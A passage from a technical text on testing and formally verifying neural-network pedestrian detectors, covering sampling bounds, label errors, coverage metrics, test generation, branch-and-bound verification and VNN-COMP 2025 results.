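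The Caltech Pedestrian Dataset, which Dollár, Wojek and colleagues published in 2009, contains about 350,000 labelled boxes in 250,000 frames, but only about 2,300 different pedestrians. If a detector found every box, a tester who treated the boxes as independent would claim a miss rate below one in 117,000. Counting each person once raises that bound to one in 770. Even this may be too optimistic, because the frames come from only 137 stretches of video, and people in the same stretch share the same weather, light and street.

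Survey statisticians use a formula for such clusters. If each cluster has $m$ cases and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases in the same cluster, then $n$ cases are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 100 clips of 300 frames each. With a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 frames are worth about 970 independent cases, and with a correlation of 0.5 about 200. The bound on the failure rate then rises from one in 10,000 to about 1.5%. More frames from the same clips would hardly improve it, while more clips would.

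### Unrepresentative samples

The bound also assumes that the test cases occur in the same proportions as on the road. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 20,000 by day and one in 1,000 at night. If 1% of the test cases are at night, its expected miss rate in the test is about one in 17,000, which meets a requirement of at most one in 10,000. If 20% of encounters on the road are at night, the true rate is about one in 4,200, which fails the requirement. A larger test with the same share of night cases would increase the tester's confidence in the result without correcting the error.

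In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues at Bosch and York warn that test data are likely to share the biases of the training data. Development teams often collect both together and then divide them. If none of the data were collected in snow, the detector has not learned about snow and the test won't reveal that gap. Burton and colleagues also point out that even a sample in exactly the right proportions may contain none of the rare, critical cases.

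Recht, Roelofs and colleagues measured how much test results depend on the way images are collected. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they built new test sets for two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 images, although the object categories were the same and nobody had tried to make the images difficult. These were image classifiers, so the drop may be a different size for pedestrian detectors. But if the requirement is at most one miss in 10,000, a rise of even a tenth of a percentage point in the miss rate would violate it.

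### Reused test sets

Recht and colleagues had set out to examine whether researchers, after years of comparing models on the same public test images, had ended up choosing models that happened to suit those images. This can happen in principle. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 5,000, twice the permitted rate, has only a 0.25% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a miss. But if a team tries 100 such versions on the same cases and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 22%.

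The ImageNet results gave little sign that models had been tuned to the test images. Models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, by an even larger margin, whereas a model tuned to the old images should have lost its lead. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on the new images mainly to their being slightly harder. These results don't settle the question for a zero-failure safety test, because a model can pass one by luck if it happens to avoid a few misses, while differences of several percentage points between models are hard to produce by luck. Teams can avoid the problem by keeping a final set of cases that nobody looks at during development and using it once. After a failure, engineers will want to add the missed case to the training data, and then it can no longer serve as a test.

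### Wrong labels

A tester compares the detector's boxes with boxes that people have drawn, and people make mistakes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, then asked people to check them. They estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in the ImageNet validation set.

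In a test of 30,000 cases, a detector at the limit of one miss in 10,000 would have about three real misses. With labels as bad as the average in that study, about 1,000 cases would be wrongly labelled, so the raw count of disagreements would be almost useless for judging the detector. Testers can correct many of these errors by rechecking every case where the detector and the label disagree, but this leaves the more dangerous errors, where the detector agrees with a wrong label. If the detector and the annotator both overlook the woman in the dark coat beside the van, the test doesn't record a miss. People and detectors are likely to find the same cases hard, such as small, dark or half-hidden figures. If annotators overlook half of the people the detector misses, the true miss rate is about twice the measured one, however many cases are tested.

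A second sensor can help, because lidar may show a person who is barely visible in the camera image. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) found three unsolved problems: how to obtain trustworthy reference data, which scenarios to test and which measures to use.

### Changes after the test

Even a perfect sample describes the operating domain only as it was when the testers drew the sample. Cities change their road signs, and people take up electric scooters. The finished vehicle may also differ from the equipment that recorded the training data. Burton and colleagues mention lenses, image filters and buffering, and a difference in any of these gives the same network different inputs. A failure bound obtained with last year's camera applies to this year's only if someone shows that the difference doesn't matter.

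### Why average precision can hide dangerous misses

Developers usually compare detectors by average precision. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between the two across all score thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1. For detectors with several classes, developers often report the mean of the average precision over all classes.

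Average precision is useful for choosing between designs, but it weights every pedestrian equally. In a test with 1,000 pedestrians, 50 of them close to the car and in its path, detector A might find all 50 and 850 of the others, while detector B finds 40 of the 50 and 880 of the others. If neither gives any false alarms, precision stays at 1 up to the highest recall each reaches, so A has an average precision of 0.90 and B has 0.92. B scores higher although it misses 10 of the 50 pedestrians who are close to the car and in its path.

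Averaging over thresholds is also a problem because the car runs at a single threshold. A detector's high score may come from boxes that the final step would discard. Increasing the miss rate from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000 lowers recall by only 0.0001, which is too small to see when developers report average precision to three decimal places.

Researchers have proposed safety-aware metrics that give more weight to missing a person who is close, moving towards the car's path or likely to be badly hurt. The weights need to be justified, because different weights can reverse the ranking of two detectors. The $3/n$ bound also doesn't apply to a weighted score, because it requires each case to pass or fail. One solution is to define a dangerous miss in advance and count how many occur. For example, a dangerous miss could be a failure to report a pedestrian for half a second while they are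 within stopping distance and in the car's path.

### The price of testing by subgroup

Suppose half-hidden children at night make up one encounter in 2,000. A test of 30,000 encounters with no misses then includes about 15 of them. Detecting all 15 gives an upper bound of 18% on the miss rate for that group. A detector that misses one such child in 20 would still detect all 15 nearly half the time.

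Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues ask for a separate argument for each such group, so each group needs its own sample. Two light conditions, three degrees of occlusion and two age groups make 12 combinations. At 30,000 failure-free cases each, the test needs 360,000 cases. If the tester wants 95% confidence that all 12 bounds hold at once, each bound needs a higher confidence level, and the total rises to about 660,000. Adding four kinds of weather would raise the number of groups to 48.

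Test cars in ordinary driving would need about 60 million encounters to meet 30,000 half-hidden children at night. Testers therefore seek out rare groups and weight each group's result by its share of real traffic when they calculate the overall failure rate. They can also accept a looser bound for some groups, which requires fewer cases but means openly tolerating a higher risk for, say, children than for adults. Staging or generating scenes is cheaper, but the results depend on how closely those scenes resemble real ones.

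Testers also have to choose the right groups of test cases. Burton and colleagues trained a small network on CityPersons, a collection of street images with labelled pedestrians, and looked for feature maps (the grids of values that single filters produce) that responded to people's lower bodies. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 test images from Munich. In one of the ten maps they list, the share of cases with a response fell from 85% to 5%, and in the others it fell to 25% or less. This gave them a reason to test people behind parked cars and prams separately from people whose heads are hidden, whereas the single label "partly occluded" would put both in the same group. The result doesn't prove that the network misses people whose legs are hidden, because Burton and colleagues measured responses inside the network, not missed detections.

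## Generating tests and measuring coverage

Randomly sampling real scenes is a slow way to find rare failures. Semi-formal testing speeds up the search by altering existing images or composing new scenes, often favouring cases that are likely to fail. Part of the procedure is defined exactly, such as a relation that two outputs must satisfy or a count of what the tests have covered.

### Metamorphic tests

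People usually have to label test images by hand. A metamorphic test avoids this because the tester only needs to know how the output should change when the image changes. Let $B(x)$ be the boxes the detector draws on image $x$, and $T$ a change to the image. The test requires

$$B(T(x)) \approx T(B(x)).$$

Adding fog to the picture of the woman beside the van should not move her box, and mirroring the picture should mirror the box. The sign $\approx$ might mean that each expected box overlaps a predicted one by at least 0.5.

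A computer can apply the change and compare the boxes millions of times, but a person has to decide how much fog to add, since thick enough fog hides the woman from everyone. The test also doesn't reveal mistakes that the detector makes in both images. For example, a detector passes if it misses the woman both in clear weather and in fog.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes two early tools that generate test images for driving models. DeepTest applies geometric changes to road images and checks the predicted steering angle, and DeepRoad uses a generative network to turn a road scene into a rainy or snowy one.

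### Differential tests

Differential testing gives the same input to several programs that do the same job and looks for disagreements. *DeepXplore* (2017) applied this to neural networks. The tool starts from an image on which several similarly trained networks agree, picks one of them, and alters the image so that this network changes its answer while the others keep theirs. With three detectors that give the woman scores $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, the search for a failure of the first one tries to increase

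$$s_2(x) + s_3(x) - \lambda_1 s_1(x) + \lambda_2 h(x),$$

where $h$ is the output of a unit that no test has switched on yet, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each goal counts. The tool calculates how each pixel affects this sum and adjusts the image step by step within fixed limits, for example by only making the whole picture lighter or darker. Suppose the scores start at 0.62, 0.70 and 0.74, and a darker version gives 0.44, 0.66 and 0.71. At a threshold of 0.5, the first detector now misses the woman and the other two still find her.

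When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the search can find errors without labels. Someone still has to decide which network is wrong and whether a camera could have recorded the darkened picture. The search misses errors that all the networks share, because they cause no disagreement. For example, if the training data contained no wheelchair users, three detectors trained on it may all miss the same wheelchair user.

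### Fuzzing and concolic testing

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the tool keeps the altered inputs that make the program do something new and alters those further. TensorFuzz, which Odena and Goodfellow published in 2018, does this for neural networks. It takes an image from its collection, alters it, runs the network on the altered image and records the outputs of a chosen layer as a list of numbers. If this list is further than a set distance from every list recorded before it, the tool adds the altered image to the collection. The tool also checks each result against a property the tester specified, for example that a compressed version of the network gives the same answer as the original.

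The distance rule and the property are exact, but the tester has to choose the layer, the distance and the permitted alterations. A new list of numbers also may not correspond to a new kind of road scene.

Concolic testing combines "concrete" runs with "symbolic" calculation, and Sun, Wu and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in 2018. Their tool runs the network on a real image and picks a unit that is off but close to switching on. It holds the on/off pattern of the earlier units fixed, which makes the sum inside the chosen unit a linear function of the pixels, and a solver finds the smallest change to the image that switches the unit on. Suppose the sum is $-0.3$ and the absolute values of its slopes with respect to the pixels add up to 20. Shifting every pixel by 0.015 in the right direction, about four brightness steps out of 255, brings the sum to zero, and a slightly larger shift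 turns the unit on. The tool then runs the network on the new image and checks whether this small change altered the output.

Random alterations would seldom produce such a precise change. But the solver works on one activation pattern at a time, so if it finds no solution, there may still be one in another pattern. The calculation is also no evidence that this particular unit was worth switching on.

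### Scenes from a formal language

A tester can also describe scenes instead of altering pictures. Scenic, a language that Fremont and colleagues presented in 2019, lets the tester fix some features of a scene and leave others to chance. A program might place a parked van at the right-hand kerb 10 to 30 metres ahead, put a pedestrian within a metre of its rear corner, and require that she be visible to the camera. The software generates scenes at random, discards those that break a requirement and passes the rest to a simulator. The simulator records the pedestrian's exact position, so nobody has to draw her bounding box by hand.

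The program defines a set of scenes and the probability of each. If the detector passes on $n$ scenes drawn independently from the program, the same $3/n$ bound applies as for a random sample of real scenes, but only for scenes drawn from that program. Engineers still have to judge whether the program's ranges and probabilities resemble a real street, and whether the simulated pictures affect the detector as camera images do.

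### Neuron coverage

Programmers often decide when to stop generating tests by measuring code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. This is useless for a neural network, because nearly every image runs the same code. In a *DeepXplore* experiment, ten random inputs ran all the code but activated at most about a third of the units. *DeepXplore* therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test has activated. As Huang and colleagues explain, the hope is that a network is less likely to contain undetected bugs if the tests have exercised more of its behaviour.

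For a set of tests $T$, a set of units $N$ and a threshold $t$,

$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t) = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : \text{some } x \in T \text{ has } \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t\,\}|}{|N|},$$

where $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ is the output of unit $n$ on input $x$, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within each layer. Take five units and two test images:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
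| Image A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Image B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

At a threshold of 0.5, image A covers units 1 and 3 and image B covers units 1 and 4, so together they cover three of the five units, or 60%. The same two images cover 100% of the units at a threshold of 0, 80% at 0.2 and 20% at 0.75.

Real networks are just as sensitive to the threshold. In the eight networks that Harel-Canada and colleagues examined, the original test images covered an average of 86% of the units at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75. This may be why published figures differ so much. *DeepXplore* reports that 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks, whereas *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the units. The latter paper also notes that wrong behaviour can still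 appear after coverage reaches 100%.

In the earlier example, where four units represent six features, a single image of a head next to a post switches on all four units. The test then reaches full coverage without including a wheel, a traffic light, a tree or a bag.

### Finer measures

Researchers responded with measures that are harder to satisfy. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of them, including the first four below. The last comes from *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues), which adapts a rule for ordinary software that requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself.

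| Measure | What the tests have to reach |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Every one of $k$ equal sections of each unit's output range in training |
| Boundary coverage | Outputs above and below each unit's range in training |
| Top-k coverage | Every unit, as one of the $k$ most active in its layer |
| Surprise coverage | Every band of distance between a test's internal state and those of the training images |
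| Sign-sign coverage | Every pair of units in neighbouring layers, with two tests showing that one unit's switching on or off, while the rest of its layer keeps its pattern, switches the other |

If each of the five units above ranged from 0 to 1 in training and $k$ is 4, there are 20 sections to reach. Images A and B reach seven of them, or 35%. Sign-sign coverage is far more demanding. For one of the aircraft networks, which has six layers of 50 units, neuron coverage has 300 goals and sign-sign coverage has 12,500.

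### Covering scenes or covering internal states

All these measures count the model's internal states. A tester can instead count combinations of scene features, such as the 48 combinations of weather, occlusion, light and age mentioned earlier. Twelve well-chosen scenes can cover every pair of values, such as rain with darkness or a child with heavy occlusion, but they leave 36 of the 48 combinations untested.

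Scene coverage is easy to interpret. A team that finds its tests include no half-hidden children in rain at night knows which images to collect, which it couldn't work out from learning that unit 48,113 never switched on. The scene list also stays valid when engineers retrain the network, whereas they have to measure internal coverage again for each version. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl raise this objection to internal coverage in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. However, a scene list covers only features that someone thought of. A person in a carnival costume who isn't on the list might still produce an unusual internal state, and this is the best argument for looking inside the network as well.

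Some measures are designed to find the relevant features automatically. Kim and colleagues also describe input distribution coverage, which uses a second network to compress images into a few numbers and counts how many combinations of these numbers the tests have reached. They report that it correlates strongly with fault detection. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared subsets of test images and found that the diversity of a subset's image features indicated fault detection better than coverage of internal states did. Byun and colleagues also compared scores based on inputs with scores based on internal states, and their results varied greatly with the dataset, the network and the settings.

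### Does higher coverage find more failures?

In early experiments with DeepGauge, a set of coverage measures, adding adversarial examples to a test set tended to raise its coverage. This seemed to support the measures, since it shows that a test set with more failures can have higher coverage. But a tester needs to know whether raising coverage finds more failures, which these results don't show.

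Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, offered another explanation for the favourable results. In their preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout the finely divided space that structural coverage measures define, while natural images were very sparse in it. A search designed to produce adversarial examples will therefore find failures almost anywhere in that space, and these failures can be wrongly attributed to the coverage measure.

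Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the question on a larger scale. They modified two standard methods of creating adversarial examples to reward more even activity among a layer's units, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the strength of this reward and other settings, they generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images for eight networks, two of which predict a car's steering angle. They then calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that caused a wrong output for each combination of network, attack method and four activation thresholds. Of the 64 correlations, only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Both strong correlations came from the same network and attack, and that network's correlations at the same thresholds were close to zero under the other attack.

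The average share of successful attacks also fell from 65% without the added term to 35% at its highest setting. The search had to activate units as well as cause errors, so effort spent on the first was not available for the second. The drop therefore doesn't mean that coverage itself prevents failures, but it is still a reason for a team with a limited budget not to make coverage the goal.

Generating tests to raise coverage also skewed them towards one digit. Harel-Canada and colleagues altered 300 correctly recognised digits, 30 of each kind, until coverage was about 40% higher. The network then classified 45% of them as 8s. An 8 activates more units than most digits do, so raising coverage pushed other digits towards that class.

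Other studies agree with this in the main:

- *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared networks instead of test sets. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with an estimate of how large a change each network can withstand.
- *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports a small experiment on sign-sign coverage with 200 test sets of 1,000 images. The correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial images was −0.54.
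- *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison with a larger network and sharper images. Methods that follow the network's slopes towards a wrong output found more failures than coverage-driven ones, and tests that raised coverage were no better for retraining. However, retraining on the slope-based tests did not repair the failures that the coverage-driven methods had found, so the two kinds of search may find different faults.

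Nearly all these experiments treat adversarial examples as the faults to be found, which Kim and colleagues regard as too narrow. A detector that has learned to predict pedestrians under traffic lights has a serious fault, but an adversarial search isn't designed to find it. So the results are strong evidence against coverage as a guide to adversarial failures, but weaker evidence about ordinary ones. Code coverage has a similar weakness in conventional software, where other researchers have found that it correlates only weakly with how well tests find bugs.

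### The case for newer measures

Several newer measures have done better in their developers' own experiments. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports a significant positive correlation between failure rate and coverage of "critical pathways" for every network tested. But this method is designed to locate faults by linking units to test outcomes, so it may show more about where known failures arise than about how thoroughly the tests have explored the network.

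NeuraL Coverage (NLC), introduced in 2023, has attracted the most detailed debate. It drops the threshold and measures how widely the outputs of a layer's units vary, and how they vary together. For a layer with $m$ units,

$$\mathrm{NLC}_{\text{layer}} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} |\mathrm{cov}(n_i, n_j)|,$$

where $\mathrm{cov}(n_i,n_j)$ is the covariance of two units' outputs over the tests, and the total is the sum over all layers. In its designers' experiments, NLC outperformed the older measures.

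Kim and colleagues object that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two images give one unit the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set cannot be a worse test. The designers try to fix this by counting only images that raise the score, but then the score depends on the order of the images. In this example, it is 100 if the ±10 pair comes first and 62.5 if the ±5 pair does. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet test images 20 times, the lowest score was between 7% and 10% below the highest, depending on the network. A single layer also contributed more than 89% of the total. Since the score has no maximum, a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

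Kim and colleagues also object to the evidence for NLC. Its designers assumed that an ordinary test set must be better than a set of slightly altered images that the network still classifies correctly, and they counted it in NLC's favor that it ranked the two that way. Kim and colleagues tested this assumption on 101 networks containing planted faults that imitate developers' mistakes. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the faults and the altered images 46. This result gives no support to the assumption that the altered set is clearly worse, though a difference of two faults is too small to show that it is better.

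Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can be useful for steering a test generator, which only needs a rising score as a signal to keep an image. They recommend judging every coverage measure by whether it helps to find planted or real faults. The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* still lists the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

### Unrealistic and wrongly labelled tests

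A generated test is useful only if the image could occur and its label is still correct. Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the published versions of DeepXplore and DeepTest and found that many driving scenes had become completely white but were still labelled with their original steering angles. No driver could steer from such an image, so the network has not failed if it predicts a different angle.

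Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, used two automatic checkers and 220 human assessors to evaluate inputs from five test generators on three classification tasks. The automatic checkers accepted 84% of the inputs as valid, meaning that they belonged to the task, but valid inputs did not always keep their expected label. For example, an altered 4 may still be a valid digit but look like a 9.

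Newer generators based on diffusion models, which build realistic pictures from noise, seem to do better overall. *DILLEMA* (2025) asked people to check 300 generated images, and 99.7% still matched their labels. But in a separate sample of images that the network had misclassified, people accepted only 82.7%. This gap is expected because an image that has lost its pedestrian nearly always counts as a miss. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 street scenes and the pedestrian has vanished from 30. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 150 of the other scenes, the tester sees 180 failures, and one in six is false. Testers should therefore check the reported failures, which are fewer and more often invalid than the other images.

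For driving scenes, human checkers agreed that DILLEMA's images preserved the road in 98.9% of cases and the pedestrians in 84.6%. The pedestrian figure is based on only 13 usable answers, so the true share could plausibly be between about 55% and 98%.

Human checks can also record doubt. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), people rate how realistic each image looks and may answer "unsure" when asked whether it still shows the original object. A high share of unsure answers suggests that the generator is producing images outside the range of sensible inputs. But an unclear image may still be an important test for a braking system, for example if it shows a person who is barely visible in the dark.

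### What a failure shows, and what a clean search shows

One valid failure refutes a claim that the detector finds every pedestrian of a certain kind, no matter how the tester found the image or how many other images passed. The same failure hardly affects a claim that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, because that claim allows some misses.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the detector may be good or the search may be poor. Testers can judge the search by planting faults and counting how many it finds. The ordinary test images, for example, exposed 44 of 101 planted faults. If a tester starts out believing there is a 50% chance that a network has a fault of this sort, a clean result from those images lowers that chance only to 36%. A search that finds 95% of such faults would lower it to about 5%. Both figures assume that planted faults are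 about as hard to find as real ones, which testers can check only against real faults they already know about.

Even a search that has found many failures may have missed others. *Can Search Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure Revealing* gives a theoretical argument that a common kind of search, which optimizes for several goals at once, covers the failing regions poorly, and supports this with experiments on an automated valet parking system and a digit classifier. If engineers fix the known failures and the same search then finds nothing, regions it never reached may still be dangerous.

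### Failure rates from a directed search

Tools often report the share of generated tests that failed, but this share depends on which scenes were tested and doesn't measure how often the detector fails on the road. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in five in dense fog and none otherwise, and one pedestrian encounter in 1,000 happens in dense fog. On the road, it misses one pedestrian in 5,000. A tool that finds this weakness and runs 90% of its tests in dense fog will report a failure rate of 18%, while a tool that never tests in fog will report zero.

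In this case the tester can correct the figure, because the share of fog is known both on the road and in the tests. The same correction works for scenes drawn from a Scenic program if someone knows how often such scenes occur in traffic. It doesn't work for most fuzzed or adversarial images, since nobody knows how likely a camera is to record those exact pixels. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test sets designed to make the network fail, and in about 23% of them it failed on every image.

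## Proving properties for whole sets of inputs

Formal verification can remove the doubt that remains after a search finds no failures, but only for a defined set of inputs. For a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, the engineer needs a proof that

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X .$$

Stability under small changes, usually called local robustness, has this form. For an image $x_0$ and a permitted change $\varepsilon$, $X$ contains every image in which each input number is within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding number in $x_0$. For a classifier, $Y$ contains the outputs that give the correct class the highest score. For the pedestrian detector, $Y$ could contain the outputs in which at least one box overlaps the woman's true box by 0.5 or more and scores at least 0.5.

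A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. A run can end with a proof, a counterexample (an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$), or no answer, usually because time ran out. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists. It is complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

### An example by hand

Take a network whose inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the brightness of two pixels:

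$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 .$$

Suppose both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so each may differ by up to 0.1 from its value in a mid-grey image, and the engineer wants to prove that $y \le 0.3$.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates a minimum and a maximum for each unit in turn. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 0.2, and their sum is at most 0.4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The output $y$ cannot reach 0.4, since $x_1$ would have to be both greater than and less than $x_2$. Interval arithmetic does not exclude this case because it bounds $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately.

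Splitting the problem by the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ solves it. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x_1 - x_2 \le 0.2$. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y = x_2 - x_1 \le 0.2$. These two cases cover every input, so $y$ never exceeds 0.2 and the property holds.

### Linear bound propagation

Another way to keep track of the connection between $h_1$ and $h_2$ is to bound each unit by straight-line formulas instead of fixed numbers. If the sum $z$ inside a unit ranges from a negative value $l$ to a positive value $u$, then for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

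$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l} .$$

In the example, $l = -0.2$ and $u = 0.2$, so $h_1 \le 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.1$ and $h_2 \le 0.5(x_2 - x_1) + 0.1$. Adding these bounds cancels the inputs and gives $y \le 0.2$, which proves the property without splitting.

In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes such formulas layer by layer until it has a linear bound on the output in terms of the inputs. The largest value of this bound over $X$ is easy to calculate. Units that stay on or stay off for every input in $X$ need no approximation, so only unsettled units, which can be either on or off, make the result less precise.

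The choice of slope also affects how tight the bound is. With $\alpha = 0$ for both units, the lower bound on $y$ is 0, which is exact. With $\alpha = 1$ for $h_1$ and $\alpha = 0$ for $h_2$, the bound is looser, at −0.2. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes automatically to tighten the bounds and runs the calculation on graphics processors.

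### Branch and bound

Linear bounds are not always tight enough. Suppose the network has a further unit, $h_3 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2 - 0.1)$, its output is $y' = h_1 - 2h_3$, and the engineer wants to prove that $y' \le 0.12$. The true maximum is 0.1. Writing $z$ for $x_1 - x_2$, the linear bounds give

$$y' \le (0.5z + 0.1) - 2\alpha(z - 0.1) .$$

The best choice, $\alpha = 0.25$, gives only $y' \le 0.15$. The engineer can again split on the sign of $z$. If $z \le 0$, both units are off and $y' = 0$. If $z \ge 0$, then $h_1$ equals $z$, and the bound becomes $z - 2\alpha(z - 0.1)$, which is 0.1 for $\alpha = 0.5$. Both results are below 0.12, so the property holds.

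Branch and bound repeats these steps automatically. The verifier calculates bounds, and if they don't prove the property, it picks an unsettled unit and creates one subproblem with the unit on and another with it off. It drops the subproblems whose bounds prove the property and splits the others. Once every unit in a subproblem is settled, the network is a single linear formula there, and a standard method can check it exactly. The procedure is therefore complete for ReLU networks, apart from rounding errors, but 100 unsettled units can lead to about $10^{30}$ subproblems.

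The number of subproblems depends heavily on which units the verifier splits first. Davis (2026) found that lookahead, which means trying out possible splits before choosing one, consistently sped up two verifiers. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, uses linear constraints to cut away parts of a subproblem that need no further checking. On one set of control problems, this more than halved the running time.

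### Exact solvers and the worst case

Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented in 2017, was an early solver for these problems. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, to ReLU units. During the search, a unit's output may violate the $\max(0,\cdot)$ rule. The solver repairs these violations one at a time and splits a unit into its on and off cases only if it has to repair that unit repeatedly.

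The original Reluplex runs on the aircraft collision avoidance networks, which have 300 units each, took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In 2025, three verifiers each settled all 186 of the competition's problems on these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

An engineer can also pass the problem to a general solver for mixed-integer programming, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unsettled unit gets a variable $a$ that is 0 or 1, with the constraints

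$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le u a, \quad h \le z - l(1-a) .$$

If $a = 1$, these constraints force $h = z$, and if $a = 0$, they force $h = 0$. If $a$ could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would give the same upper line as linear bound propagation. α,β-CROWN uses this approach for smaller networks.

No known method is fast for all ReLU networks. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a huge class of other hard problems. One of the competition's benchmarks shows why, because it turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit $\max(0,\, x_b - x_a - x_c)$ gives 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. The inputs could also lie between 0 and 1, so for each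 input the network calculates

$$\max(0, x) - \max(0, 2x-1),$$

which is zero only at 0 and 1. An input for which all these values are zero is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

No one knows whether an efficient algorithm for NP-complete problems exists. Some stronger claims about how long solving them must take relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. NP-completeness doesn't depend on that hypothesis. It describes only the worst case, so it doesn't show that a particular detector is hard to verify. In 2025, three verifiers solved all 100 of the competition's puzzle networks, which had up to 100 variables.

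### VNN-COMP 2025

The annual VNN-COMP competition is the best public evidence of what verifiers can do. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost, and the teams choose their settings before they see the final problems. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. An uncertain answer therefore raises the expected score only if it is more than about 94% likely to be right.

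Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT, which adapts techniques from logic solvers, and PyRAT, which tracks sets of possible values through the network. On the 16 main benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems. All 124 that it left open came from image benchmarks. Its results on some of the image benchmarks, including three from the competition's second track, were as follows:

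| Benchmark | Weights in the network | Input numbers | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 (36%) |
| TinyImageNet (small photos) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 (13%) |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 (38%) |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 | 5 | 1 (1%) |
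| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 (4%) |
| VGG-16 (photos) | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

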